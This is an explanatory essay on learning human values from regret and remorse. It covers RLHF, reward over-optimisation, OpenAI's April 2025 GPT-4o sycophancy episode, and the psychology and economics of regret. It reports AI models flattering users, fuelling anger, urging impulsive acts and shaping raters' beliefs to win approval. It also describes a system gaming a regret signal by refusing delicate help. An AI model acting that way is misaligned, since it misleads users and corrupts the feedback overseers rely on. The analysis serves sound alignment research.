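# Using human regret and remorse as feedback signals for value learning

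## How AI systems learn from human approval, and the case for using regret

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people care about from their behaviour, judgements or reactions, and act on it. It is needed because nobody has managed to write down what makes advice good or a joke unkind in a form a computer could apply, though most people recognise both when they see them. So developers collect human reactions and train a system to predict them.

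The human reactions used to train AI systems are mostly quick. A person reads an answer and rates it, or picks the better of two, during the conversation or just after it. This immediate approval comes before anyone knows what the answer will lead to. Later, people can also feel regret, the painful sense that another choice would have been better, and remorse, which is pain at having done wrong. An AI system might learn more about what people value from these later feelings, or from people's forecasts of them, than from quick ratings.

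Suppose someone who is angry with a friend asks a chatbot to draft a message. The draft is harsh and makes every point the person wanted to make, and the person gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. The next day the friend has not replied, and the person rereads the message and wishes they had never sent it. A system that learns only from the thumbs-up will tend to write more messages like this one, even though the person regretted sending it.

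### How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. In an influential early experiment in 2017, people compared clips of a program playing Atari games. The method became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers take a model that only continues text and train it on good answers to questions until it behaves like an assistant. Next, people read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022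 model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts in the last step.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score *r* and turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a judge will prefer one to the other:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

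Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Developers fit the model by adjusting it so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scored the chosen answer one point below. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the order the person chose.

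Only the difference between the answers' scores matters. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. Comparing two bad answers therefore teaches the model which one is less bad, but not that both are bad.

The formula has no term for time either, so what the reward model learns depends on when people are asked. Suppose that people in the middle of a quarrel prefer the harsh draft to a milder one 73 times in 100. The reward model will learn to score the harsh draft one point higher. If the same people choose again the next day and prefer the mild draft 73 times in 100, a model trained on those choices with the same algorithm will score the harsh draft one point lower.

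In the last step the training algorithm looks for a version of the assistant, written π, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is a prompt and *y* the assistant's answer. The first part is the average score from the reward model. The second is a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers drift away from those of the model it started as, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and an assistant that trains against it for long enough starts to score well for the wrong reasons. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and considers it unavoidable in RLHF. In one demonstration, from 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half,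 and trained an assistant against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

That test can detect when an assistant has learned the quirks of one reward model, but it can't detect a mistake that the raters share, because both halves of the data contain it. If most people like the harsh message when they first read it, both reward models will score it highly.

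By 2026 human comparisons were one training signal among several. For mathematics and programming, developers use a program that tests whether the answer is correct or the code runs, and the result is the reward. AI models can also replace human raters. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a model criticise and compare answers using written principles, and many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt and applied by an AI judge. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but introduce systematic biases into the model being trained.

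These signals have reduced the need for human approval but not eliminated it. An automatic check can confirm that a program runs, but no comparable check can confirm that sending a message to a friend was a good idea. A written principle against cruelty might well have softened the harsh draft, so regret is not the only alternative to the thumbs-up. But someone still has to choose the principles and find out whether people are better off with the answers they produce.

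### Why immediate approval can mislead

Whether advice is good usually depends on what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates the advice on the spot has to guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the guess as a "foresight value":

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

*z* is the person's state of mind at the end of the conversation, *b* is what the person in that state believes about the world, *s* is a possible state of the world, and *EU* is how well things can be expected to go for the person from *s*. The weak point is *z*, because the conversation helped to produce it, so the system's own words affect the beliefs that go into the rating.

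A system can therefore earn a better rating either by giving advice that turns out better or by making the person more optimistic about advice that is no better than before, and training rewards both equally. This requires no intention to deceive, because the algorithm makes whatever raised the score more likely, and a hopeful description of a bad purchase can raise the score as much as a good purchase. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Their remedy is a training method that shows raters simulated consequences before asking for a verdict. It is a form of hindsight feedback, meaning a judgement that a person makes after seeing what happened.

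A rater may misjudge an AI system's behaviour because they do not know its consequences or because the system has influenced them. The second problem is worse. Raters who guess independently may err in either direction, and with enough raters some of the errors cancel. If the system influences their guesses, the errors favour whatever makes it look good, and collecting more ratings does not remove that bias.

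Some evidence comes from ordinary use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often collect feedback before users have acted on an answer, checked its claims or experienced any consequences. They followed eight people for two weeks and asked them to rate some conversations again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Where trust in the answer changed, it mostly fell, though eight people are far too few to show how common this is.

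In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, let the chatbot make their moral judgments, or act in ways that did not fit their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical, but the ratings give no sign that users found these exchanges off-putting.

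The conversations included real versions of the harsh message. Sharma and colleagues describe about fifty in which people had sent partners, relatives and former partners messages drafted or coached by the chatbot, and then came back sorry. One typical complaint was "It wasn't me." Detected cases in which people had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice were rare, roughly one conversation in 5,500. The true number is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return to the chatbot and report it. Among the rated conversations, these cases often contained expressions of regret and had a thumbs-up rate well below average. So users gave high approval when the danger was only potential, but not after they had seen the result.

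### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company misled by immediate approval is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model it then offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user said that they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

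OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update as a whole had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the button ratings.

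User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the model. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

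OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it added that it was improving how it measured lasting usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". That leaves open what to measure. A company could ask people again after a week, track whether they keep using the product, or look for signs that they regret taking the advice.

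### The case for regret, in five premises

Asking the sender the next day which draft was better would produce hindsight feedback, whether or not the sender felt anything. Experienced regret is the feeling itself. Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel later, before making a choice, and a chatbot could in principle ask about it before the message goes out. Machine-learning papers also use "regret" as a technical term for the measured shortfall of an action from the best one available, which involves no feeling. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds this technical regret into a training method.

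The case for learning from the emotions runs as follows.

1. **Regret and remorse depend on what a person values.** Someone who cared nothing for the friendship, and nothing for being kind, would have little reason to wish the message unsent. The feeling is therefore evidence that the sender does care about such things.

2. **People feel, report or predict them accurately enough.** A chatbot has no access to the feeling. It has a sentence that the sender types the next day, or an answer to the question "Will you regret this?". Those words have to track the feeling, or the forecast has to come true, often enough for the person's values to show through the errors.

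3. **They carry information that immediate approval lacks.** The thumbs-up came while the sender was still angry and before the friend's silence. The regret came after both, so it can reflect consequences that the sender had not foreseen and concerns that anger had pushed aside.

4. **A learner can separate that information from luck, false belief, temperament and social pressure.** The sender may regret the message only because the friend happened to read it on a terrible day, or because of a mistaken belief that the friend was hurt. Some people regret almost everything they send. Others feel bad because a third person told them they should. A system that treats all of this as evidence of the sender's values will learn the wrong lesson.

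5. **The signal stays informative when developers train a system to reduce it.** A chatbot can bring down the number of regretted messages by writing better ones. It can also do so by refusing to help with anything delicate, or by persuading senders afterwards that the friend deserved it. The premise requires that lower regret continues to mean that people are getting more of what they value.

If all five hold, a system that learns from regret and remorse as well as immediate approval will learn more about what people value than one that learns from approval alone. But some could hold without the others. For example, regret might reveal people's values, and a learner might be able to filter out luck and social pressure, but the signal might become less reliable once developers train a system to optimize it. Developers could then still count regretted messages to check a chatbot trained in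 some other way, provided they kept that count out of the training.

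## What regret, remorse, guilt and shame each judge

Someone who sent the harsh message might feel bad the next day in several ways. They may be disappointed because they expected an apology and got silence. They may regret not sending a milder draft, which they think would have brought a reply. They may feel guilty for doing something cruel, feel remorse as they keep thinking about how much it hurt their friend, or feel ashamed because they decide that they are a cruel person. A system that recorded all of this as "user unhappy with message" would lose most of what it could have learned, because the sender is judging something different in each case.

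### What each emotion evaluates

The table gives the typical form of each emotion.

| Emotion | What the person judges | What they compare it with | Must they feel responsible? | Must someone else come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | An outcome | What they expected | No | No |
| Regret | A choice, its outcome, or both | What another choice would have brought | Usually | No |
| Remorse | An act and its effect on someone | What they should have done | Yes | Usually |
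| Guilt | An act | A moral standard | Yes | Usually |
| Shame | Themselves | The person they want to be | No | No |

Disappointment and regret can follow from the same event. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) describes a study in which people recalled an intense experience of one or the other and rated it on nine-point scales. People who recalled regret reported a stronger urge to kick themselves (7.1 versus 5.2) and to correct their mistake (6.8 versus 4.9), while those who recalled disappointment felt more powerless (7.1 versus 5.8). In a study of dissatisfied customers, disappointment led people to complain to the company, while regret led them to switch to another company, and regretful customers tended to talk about the experience less. If chatbot users behave the same way, developers will hear more from disappointed users than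 from regretful ones.

Guilt is harder to separate from regret. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor. In one version they trip over the shoes at night and break a foot, and in the other their mother does. Average guilt, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.3 when they were hurt and 7.8 when their mother was. Regret was 6.3 and 7.2, a difference small enough to be chance. So people regret harming themselves about as much as harming others, but feel guiltier about harming others. Someone who types "I regret that" may therefore mean either emotion.

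The strength of the feeling is also hard to compare between people. In *Generality and cultural variation in the experience of regret* (2014), Breugelmans, Zeelenberg and colleagues found that Americans felt regret more intensely about outcomes that affected themselves, and Taiwanese participants about outcomes that affected others.

People who feel remorse or guilt believe that they did something wrong and take responsibility for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*. People can feel regret without that belief. All three emotions can be mild or severe, so intensity does not distinguish remorse or guilt from regret. In *Cousins of Regret*, the philosopher Adam Morton writes that a person who feels guilt imagines the point of view of an authority who condemns the act, while a person who feels remorse imagines the victim's. In his example of remorse, someone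 helps a friend get an addictive drug, and the friend is grateful at the time but later dies of an overdose.

Most psychologists say that guilt is about what a person did and shame is about who they are. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, object that people can feel guilty for being selfish, which is a trait, and ashamed of one particular flaw without condemning themselves as a whole. They propose that guilt is about being responsible for harm, and shame is about falling short of the person one wants to be. An experiment reported in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* only partly supports this proposal. Greater harm raised guilt more than shame, as the proposal would suggest, but greater responsibility raised shame more than guilt.

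The difference between guilt and shame matters for a learner because guilt is usually about something the person could have done differently. People can also be ashamed of their looks or a disability, which a better answer from a chatbot would not have changed.

### The two parts of regret

In *Regret in Decision Making*, Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) propose decision justification theory, which divides regret into the judgement that the outcome was worse than it might have been and self-blame for having chosen badly.

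Regret about a choice and regret about its outcome can occur separately. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, borrow an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which someone drives home from a party slightly drunk and regrets that choice the next morning, even though they got home safely. Connolly and Reb (2005), in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, describe the opposite case, a patient who regrets that their cancer has come back but doesn't regret having declined further treatment after the first round.

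Several experiments support the division. In one, people judged how much regret a football coach would feel after a defeat. They expected more regret from a coach who had changed the line-up if the team had been winning before, and from one who had left it alone if the team had been losing. The defeat was the same each time, so the difference came from whether the coach had a good reason for the decision.

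Another experiment concerned fictional students who moved from a better class to a mediocre one. People expected them to feel considerable regret even if a computer had moved them, and more if they had chosen the move. The theory predicts this, since only those who chose can blame themselves. But the regret expected after the computer's move conflicts with Zeelenberg and Pieters's claim that people feel regret only about things they helped to cause. Connolly and Reb also doubt the textbook view that regret comes from comparing choices and disappointment from comparing luck, because the only direct test they knew of failed to confirm it. In both the coach and the student experiments, people predicted the feelings of characters in a story, so the results are weaker evidence about what people feel after their own decisions.

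A learner could draw different lessons from the two parts. If the sender writes "My friend isn't speaking to me", the learner can infer that the friendship matters to them. If they write "I shouldn't have sent anything while I was that angry", it can infer how they want to make such decisions, and could suggest waiting next time. That suggestion would be right even when an angry message happens to be well received.

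Confusing the two leads to bad advice. A system that learned only from outcomes would count the drunk driver's trip home as a success. A system that treated all regret as criticism of the choice would learn from the cancer patient to recommend the declined treatment, even though the patient still thinks declining it was right. The answer to "How much do you regret this?" combines the two parts, so it can lead to either mistake. Connolly and Reb recommend measuring them separately, and they further split self-blame into regret about the option chosen and regret about how it was chosen.

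Separate questions would not fully solve the problem. Connolly and Reb suspect that Sugden's driver is unusual, because people mostly look for faults in a decision after it has turned out badly. If they are right, a system would receive little feedback about reckless decisions that happened not to turn out badly.

### Four hard cases

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay "Moral Luck", imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger would be horrified too, but the driver feels something more, because he was the one who killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. The driver's friends would rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought that people would have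 doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

Philosophers disagree about whether the feeling is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar driver and suggests that human emotions are not finely tuned enough for guilt to match how much blame a person deserves. Daniel Telech, by contrast, argues that guilt-like feelings in blameless people get something right. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* defends a related reading of Williams, on which people can evaluate their past acts by more than what they could have taken into account at the time. If so, agent-regret is more than a lesson for the next decision.

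A system should infer that the driver values the child's life and minds terribly that he was the one who ended it. He may also want to do something for the parents. The system should not infer that he drove badly or that it should advise people like him against driving. Decision justification theory divides regret into self-blame for a bad choice and a wish that things had gone differently. His feeling doesn't obviously fit either part, since he made no bad choice and feels more than a wish. A system that sorted all regret into those two parts could easily mistake his pain for an admission of fault.

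People can also regret a sacrifice they would make again. Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad to look after her father. Years later she regrets the career she gave up, but says she would do the same again. In a lighter example from Morton, an adult regrets never learning the saxophone but knows they were right to spend their teenage years on sport, because they had more talent for athletics than for music.

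The woman's regret is evidence that she values the job highly, and her willingness to repeat the choice is evidence that she values caring for her father more. A system that took regret to mean she preferred the forgone option would get her preference backwards, while one that looked only at her choice would miss how much she gave up. A system that used both pieces of evidence could look for a way to recover some of what she lost, such as a job she could do from her father's house.

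"I would do it again" is also imperfect evidence. Williams also wrote about the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to pursue his art. Dan-Cohen (2007), in *Luck and Identity*, argues that a successful Gauguin could not coherently regret leaving, because the decision launched the project that came to define him. A system should not infer from his lack of regret that leaving was right, or that his family's loss was small, because his later judgement rests partly on values that the choice helped to create.

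A thief who regrets only that the police caught him still feels real regret. He compares prison with the freedom he would have had if he had stayed at home or worn gloves, and he blames himself for choosing badly. But he doesn't believe he did anything wrong, so he feels no remorse. He may not feel ashamed either. Miceli and Castelfranchi argue that people feel shame only when they share the standard by which others condemn them, and that fear of disapproval is a different emotion.

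A system should infer from the thief's regret that he values his freedom and perhaps his reputation, but not that he values honesty or other people's property. His regret depends on what he values, as premise 1 requires, but a system that tried to spare him further regret might help him avoid the police. So even a perfect reading of someone's regret doesn't settle whether a system should act on it. To tell him apart from a remorseful thief, a system could ask whether he would still wish he hadn't stolen if nobody had found out. The answer would help only if it were honest, and a thief facing a judge has good reason to claim remorse.

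Finally, people can regret either of two good options. Zeelenberg and Pieters report experiments in which merely choosing produced immediate regret and made the rejected option more attractive. Someone who chooses a flat near their friends over one near the sea may soon start to miss the sea, but would have missed their friends if they had chosen the other flat.

If someone chooses a flat near their friends and regrets not living by the sea, the system should infer that both things matter to them and that neither flat offers both, not that they chose the wrong flat. Otherwise it would recommend the flat by the sea to the next person with the same tastes, then reverse that recommendation when they reported missing their friends. To learn which flat is better, it would have to compare how much regret follows each choice among similar people. If three in ten regret each choice, regret gives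 no reason to prefer either flat.

### Are emotions judgements of value?

In some of these cases, people's feelings seem to conflict with their beliefs. How much weight a learner should give those feelings depends partly on what emotions are.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements of value. Someone who grieves is judging that they have lost a person of great importance to their life. One argument for this view is that emotions are about something and respond to reasons. If the sender learns that the friend's phone was broken and that the friend found the message funny, much of the regret is likely to go, whereas the same news would not relieve a headache. The view also explains how regret and remorse can differ even when they feel equally painful, since a person who feels remorse also judges that they did wrong.

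If Nussbaum is right, people who feel regret are making a judgement about what matters, even if they can't put it into words. Their regret might then reveal values they would leave out if asked to list what they care about.

The main objection comes from recalcitrant emotions, which persist even though the person rejects the judgement that seems to go with them. Someone can be terrified of a spider that they know is harmless. Morton points out that regret can likewise persist after a person concludes on reflection that they did the right thing. The judgement can also occur without the emotion, as when a calculating psychopath recognises that he shouldn't have done something but feels nothing. Morton thinks most philosophers now reject the idea that thoughts are central to emotion. He describes emotions as a kind of pressure, which people can feel without endorsing and often ought to resist.

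Nussbaum can reply that people often hold contradictory beliefs, and that the person who fears the spider has two of them. But this seems to misdescribe the fear. Someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut is confused about the facts, while the person who fears the spider isn't and would happily bet that it is harmless. The objection is therefore persuasive against the claim that an emotion is always a judgement the person accepts. Emotions could still carry information about values, because even unwelcome regret is usually about something the person has some reason to care about.

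*The Regret Elements Scale* measures the painful feeling that follows a bad event separately from the understanding that one made a poor decision. A system that asked about both could at least detect when they diverge.

The system would still have to decide whether to follow a person's guilt or their considered judgement, and considered judgement is not always the better guide. Morton discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this wrongs Jim's owner, so his conscience torments him and he concludes that he has done wrong. But he realises that he would feel just as bad if he gave Jim up. A system that trusted either Huck's guilt or his considered judgement would help him return Jim to slavery. Only the bad feeling he expects from betraying Jim would lead it to help Jim stay free.

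### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1, that regret and remorse depend on what a person values, is mostly right. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans quote the psychologist Janet Landman, who wrote that genuine regret shows we have standards "we still care about". The hard cases, even the thief's, fit this premise.

But "still" is too strong. Huck's guilt comes from the standards of the people who brought him up, and his sympathy for Jim conflicts with those standards. Morton also describes people who suffered abuse or violence and, years later, tend to blame themselves for unrelated misfortunes. Their self-blame is better evidence of what happened to them than of what they value.

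A system that learned only from regret might learn more about people's ambitions than about their obligations. In two studies with 1,998 Chinese and American participants, reported in *The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from guilt*, Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people felt more regret about failing to be the person they wanted to be than about failing to be the person they thought they ought to be.

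If a user writes "I regret sending it" about a message to a friend, a system can be fairly confident that something about the message or its result mattered to them. It can't tell what that was, how much it mattered compared with everything else, or whether the user agrees with the feeling on reflection. It could find out some of this by asking what the user wishes they had done instead, and whether they would still wish it if the friend hadn't minded. A user who wishes they had said nothing needs different help next time from one who wishes the message had been kinder.

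## Regret theory and how the wish to avoid regret shapes choices

People can respond to regret before they feel it. Someone who decides not to send a harsh message because they imagine rereading it tomorrow is acting on anticipated regret. If many people choose this way, their choices carry information about the regret they expect, and a system trained on those choices learns some of it without anyone being asked about regret. Economists have had a mathematical theory of anticipated regret since 1982. It implies that a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which a standard reward model cannot represent.

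### The theories of 1982

David Bell published one version of the theory that year, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another. Both tried to explain why people's choices between gambles in experiments often departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Under that theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Bell suggested that this rule seemed to fail because it counted only the money. People may discover afterwards that another option would have been better, and they might give up some money to avoid that discovery.

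Loomes and Sugden started from what they called choiceless utility, the satisfaction an outcome would bring if it simply arrived without the person having chosen it. Suppose someone must choose between A and B, and that in one possible state of the world A would bring choiceless utility *a* and B would bring *b*. If they choose A, they get *a* plus a feeling that depends on the gap between the two, *R*(*a* − *b*). This feeling is negative when B would have been better, which is regret, and positive when A was better, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. If they choose B, they get *b* + *R*(*b* − *a*). In that state, then, the advantage of choosing A is

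$$[a + R(a-b)] - [b + R(b-a)] = (a-b) + R(a-b) - R(b-a)$$

Writing *x* for the gap *a* − *b* turns the right-hand side into a single function:

$$Q(x) = x + R(x) - R(-x)$$

The person doesn't know which state will occur, so they weight the advantage in each state *s* by its probability. They prefer A to B when

$$\sum_s p_s\, Q(a_s - b_s) > 0$$

Swapping the two options only changes the sign, because *Q*(−*x*) = −*Q*(*x*).

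Regret changes what someone chooses only when the feeling grows out of proportion to the gap. If it grows in proportion, so that *R*(*x*) = *kx*, then *Q*(*x*) = (1 + 2*k*)*x*, and the sum is the ordinary difference in expected utility multiplied by a constant. A person like this might feel a great deal of regret and still make the same choices as someone who never felt any.

The theory assumes that *Q* is convex for gains, so doubling the gap more than doubles *Q*. Economists call this regret aversion, because a person with a convex *Q* will accept several small shortfalls to avoid the chance of one large one. It could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. The premium and the ticket price are small regrets, while going without insurance or a ticket risks a large regret if the house burns down or the number comes up. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*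 (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2007) lists this among several departures from expected utility that a convex *Q* can account for.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose that there are three equally likely states and three options. The payoffs are in units of choiceless utility.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

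Let *Q*(*x*) = *x*|*x*|, which squares each gap and keeps its sign. A is worse than B by 1 in each of the first two states and better by 2 in the third, so the unweighted sum is −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, and A beats B. B is worse than C by 1 in the first and third states and better by 2 in the second, so B beats C with the same sum. C is better than A by 2 in the first state and worse by 1 in each of the others, so C beats A, again with a sum of 2. Multiplying by each state's probability of one third reduces every sum to two thirds but doesn't change the preferences.

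A simple regret function is enough to produce the same circle of preferences. If *R*(*x*) = *x*|*x*|/2, then *Q*(*x*) = *x* + *x*|*x*|. The gaps in each comparison add up to zero, so the *x* term adds nothing and the three sums are still 2.

Each option gives a one-third chance of 0, of 1 and of 2, so considered separately they are equally good. The preferences come entirely from which payoffs occur together. Picking B over A carries a one-third chance of finding out that you missed out by 2, while picking A over B never means missing out by more than 1.

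No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted to such choices. Suppose 100 people compare each pair, and 73 prefer A to B, 73 prefer B to C, and 73 prefer C to A. Each option wins 73 comparisons against one rival and 27 against the other, for a total of 100 out of 200. The best-fitting scores predict each option's total wins correctly, and three equal scores do this. The reward model would therefore predict an even split for every pair, just as it would if everyone had tossed a coin.

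Uneven data can make the error worse. If developers collect comparisons of A with B and of B with C but never of C with A, the model will score A one point above B and B one point above C. It will then predict that 88% of people prefer A to C, when 73% prefer C. Developers could instead train a model that takes both options together and predicts which one a person will choose. This model could learn the circular preference, but it would not give each option the single score that the last step of RLHF maximises.

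Critics of regret theory worry that a person with circular preferences could be used as a "money pump". Someone who holds B would pay a little to swap it for A, a little more to swap A for C, and more again to swap C for B, ending up where they began with less money. Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extends the theory to choices among more than two options and shows that, under the extended theory, such a person would not keep swapping forever or pay until they were bankrupt. A preference between two options can depend on what else is on offer, so someone who sees all three need not treat the choice as a series of separate swaps.

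### Savage's minimax regret rule

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different way of using regret. The decision-maker works out how far each option falls short of the best option in each possible state of the world, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is a form of technical regret, and it requires neither feelings nor probabilities.

Leaving out the probabilities makes a large practical difference. Suppose someone can take a sure payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. They could miss out on 9 by taking the sure payoff but only 1 by taking the gamble, so Savage's rule picks the gamble even if its chance of success is one in a million. Expected utility favours the gamble only if that chance is above 10%. Regret theory with *Q*(*x*) = *x*|*x*| weighs 81 times the chance of success against the chance of failure,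 so it favours the gamble if the chance of success is above about 1.2%.

Savage's rule suits someone who has no idea how likely each state is and wants a guaranteed limit on how much they could miss out by. Its ranking of options also depends on what else is available. When the options in the table are offered two at a time, the rule produces the same circular preferences as regret theory. When all three are offered together, each has a largest shortfall of 2, so the rule ranks them equally.

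### Do people choose differently when they expect to find out?

Zeelenberg explains in *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making* that regret after a decision depends largely on knowing how the rejected alternatives turned out. Researchers can therefore test for anticipated regret by keeping the options the same and changing only what people expect to learn about the outcomes.

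People who make a safe choice often don't learn how the alternative would have turned out, so their choice could come from either regret aversion or a dislike of risk. Someone who keeps their savings in the bank, for example, may never check what a particular share would have earned. In *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996), Zeelenberg, Beattie and two colleagues separated the two motives by having people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble. Everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some also expected to learn the result of the riskier gamble whichever one they picked, and others expected to learn the result of the safer one. This difference wouldn't matter to someone who only disliked risk, but people leaned towards the gamble whose result they were going to see anyway, even when it was the riskier one. By choosing it, they avoided having a known alternative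 to compare it with.

In a follow-up, *Consequences of regret aversion 2* (1997), Zeelenberg and Beattie found similar effects in investment decisions and in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Expecting to learn what would have happened had they chosen differently influenced what people did and could make them take more risks. In a further experiment, people received this information, and it changed how much regret they felt and what they decided next.

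The Dutch Postcode Lottery, whose winning numbers are postcodes, offers a version of the same test outside the laboratory. Anyone who lives at a winning postcode but has not bought a ticket can find out that they would have won, and their neighbours may be celebrating. In the National State Lottery, someone who does not play cannot know which ticket they would have held. In *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (2004), Zeelenberg and Pieters compared the two lotteries in four studies. They questioned 100 people on the street, then 200 members of a national panel, and later 400 more panel members, half of whom played each lottery. Anticipated regret influenced decisions about playing, and its influence depended on what the lottery would reveal. But participants were not randomly assigned to a lottery, so people who are especially sensitive to their neighbours' luck may have been more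 likely to play the Postcode Lottery.

Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, ran experiments that avoid this problem. They gave people a lottery ticket and offered a bonus for exchanging it. Many refused, though the exchange would have left them better off. More people agreed when the original ticket came in a sealed envelope, so they could not later learn that they had given away the winning number. A sealed envelope might also make people less attached to a ticket, since they have never seen its number. A second experiment makes it less likely that this fully explains the result, because more people also exchanged their ticket when the researchers increased how much they might regret keeping it. In both experiments, differences in anticipated regret statistically accounted for the effect on choices.

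These studies concern small gambles, and people might care less about regret when a decision affects their health. *Anticipated regret and health behavior*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants. Anticipated regret correlated with people's intentions at 0.50 and with their behavior at 0.29. For example, people would be more likely to get a vaccination if they expected to regret skipping it, and less likely if they expected to regret having it. Anticipated regret was generally a better predictor than other negative emotions people expected to feel, or than their estimates of the risk.

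A correlation of 0.29 means anticipated regret accounts for about 8% of the variation in behaviour, which is modest but useful for a single question. It doesn't show that anticipated regret caused the behaviour, because someone who has already decided to get vaccinated has good reason to say they would regret not doing it. The feedback experiments are better evidence of causation because the researchers controlled what people expected to learn.

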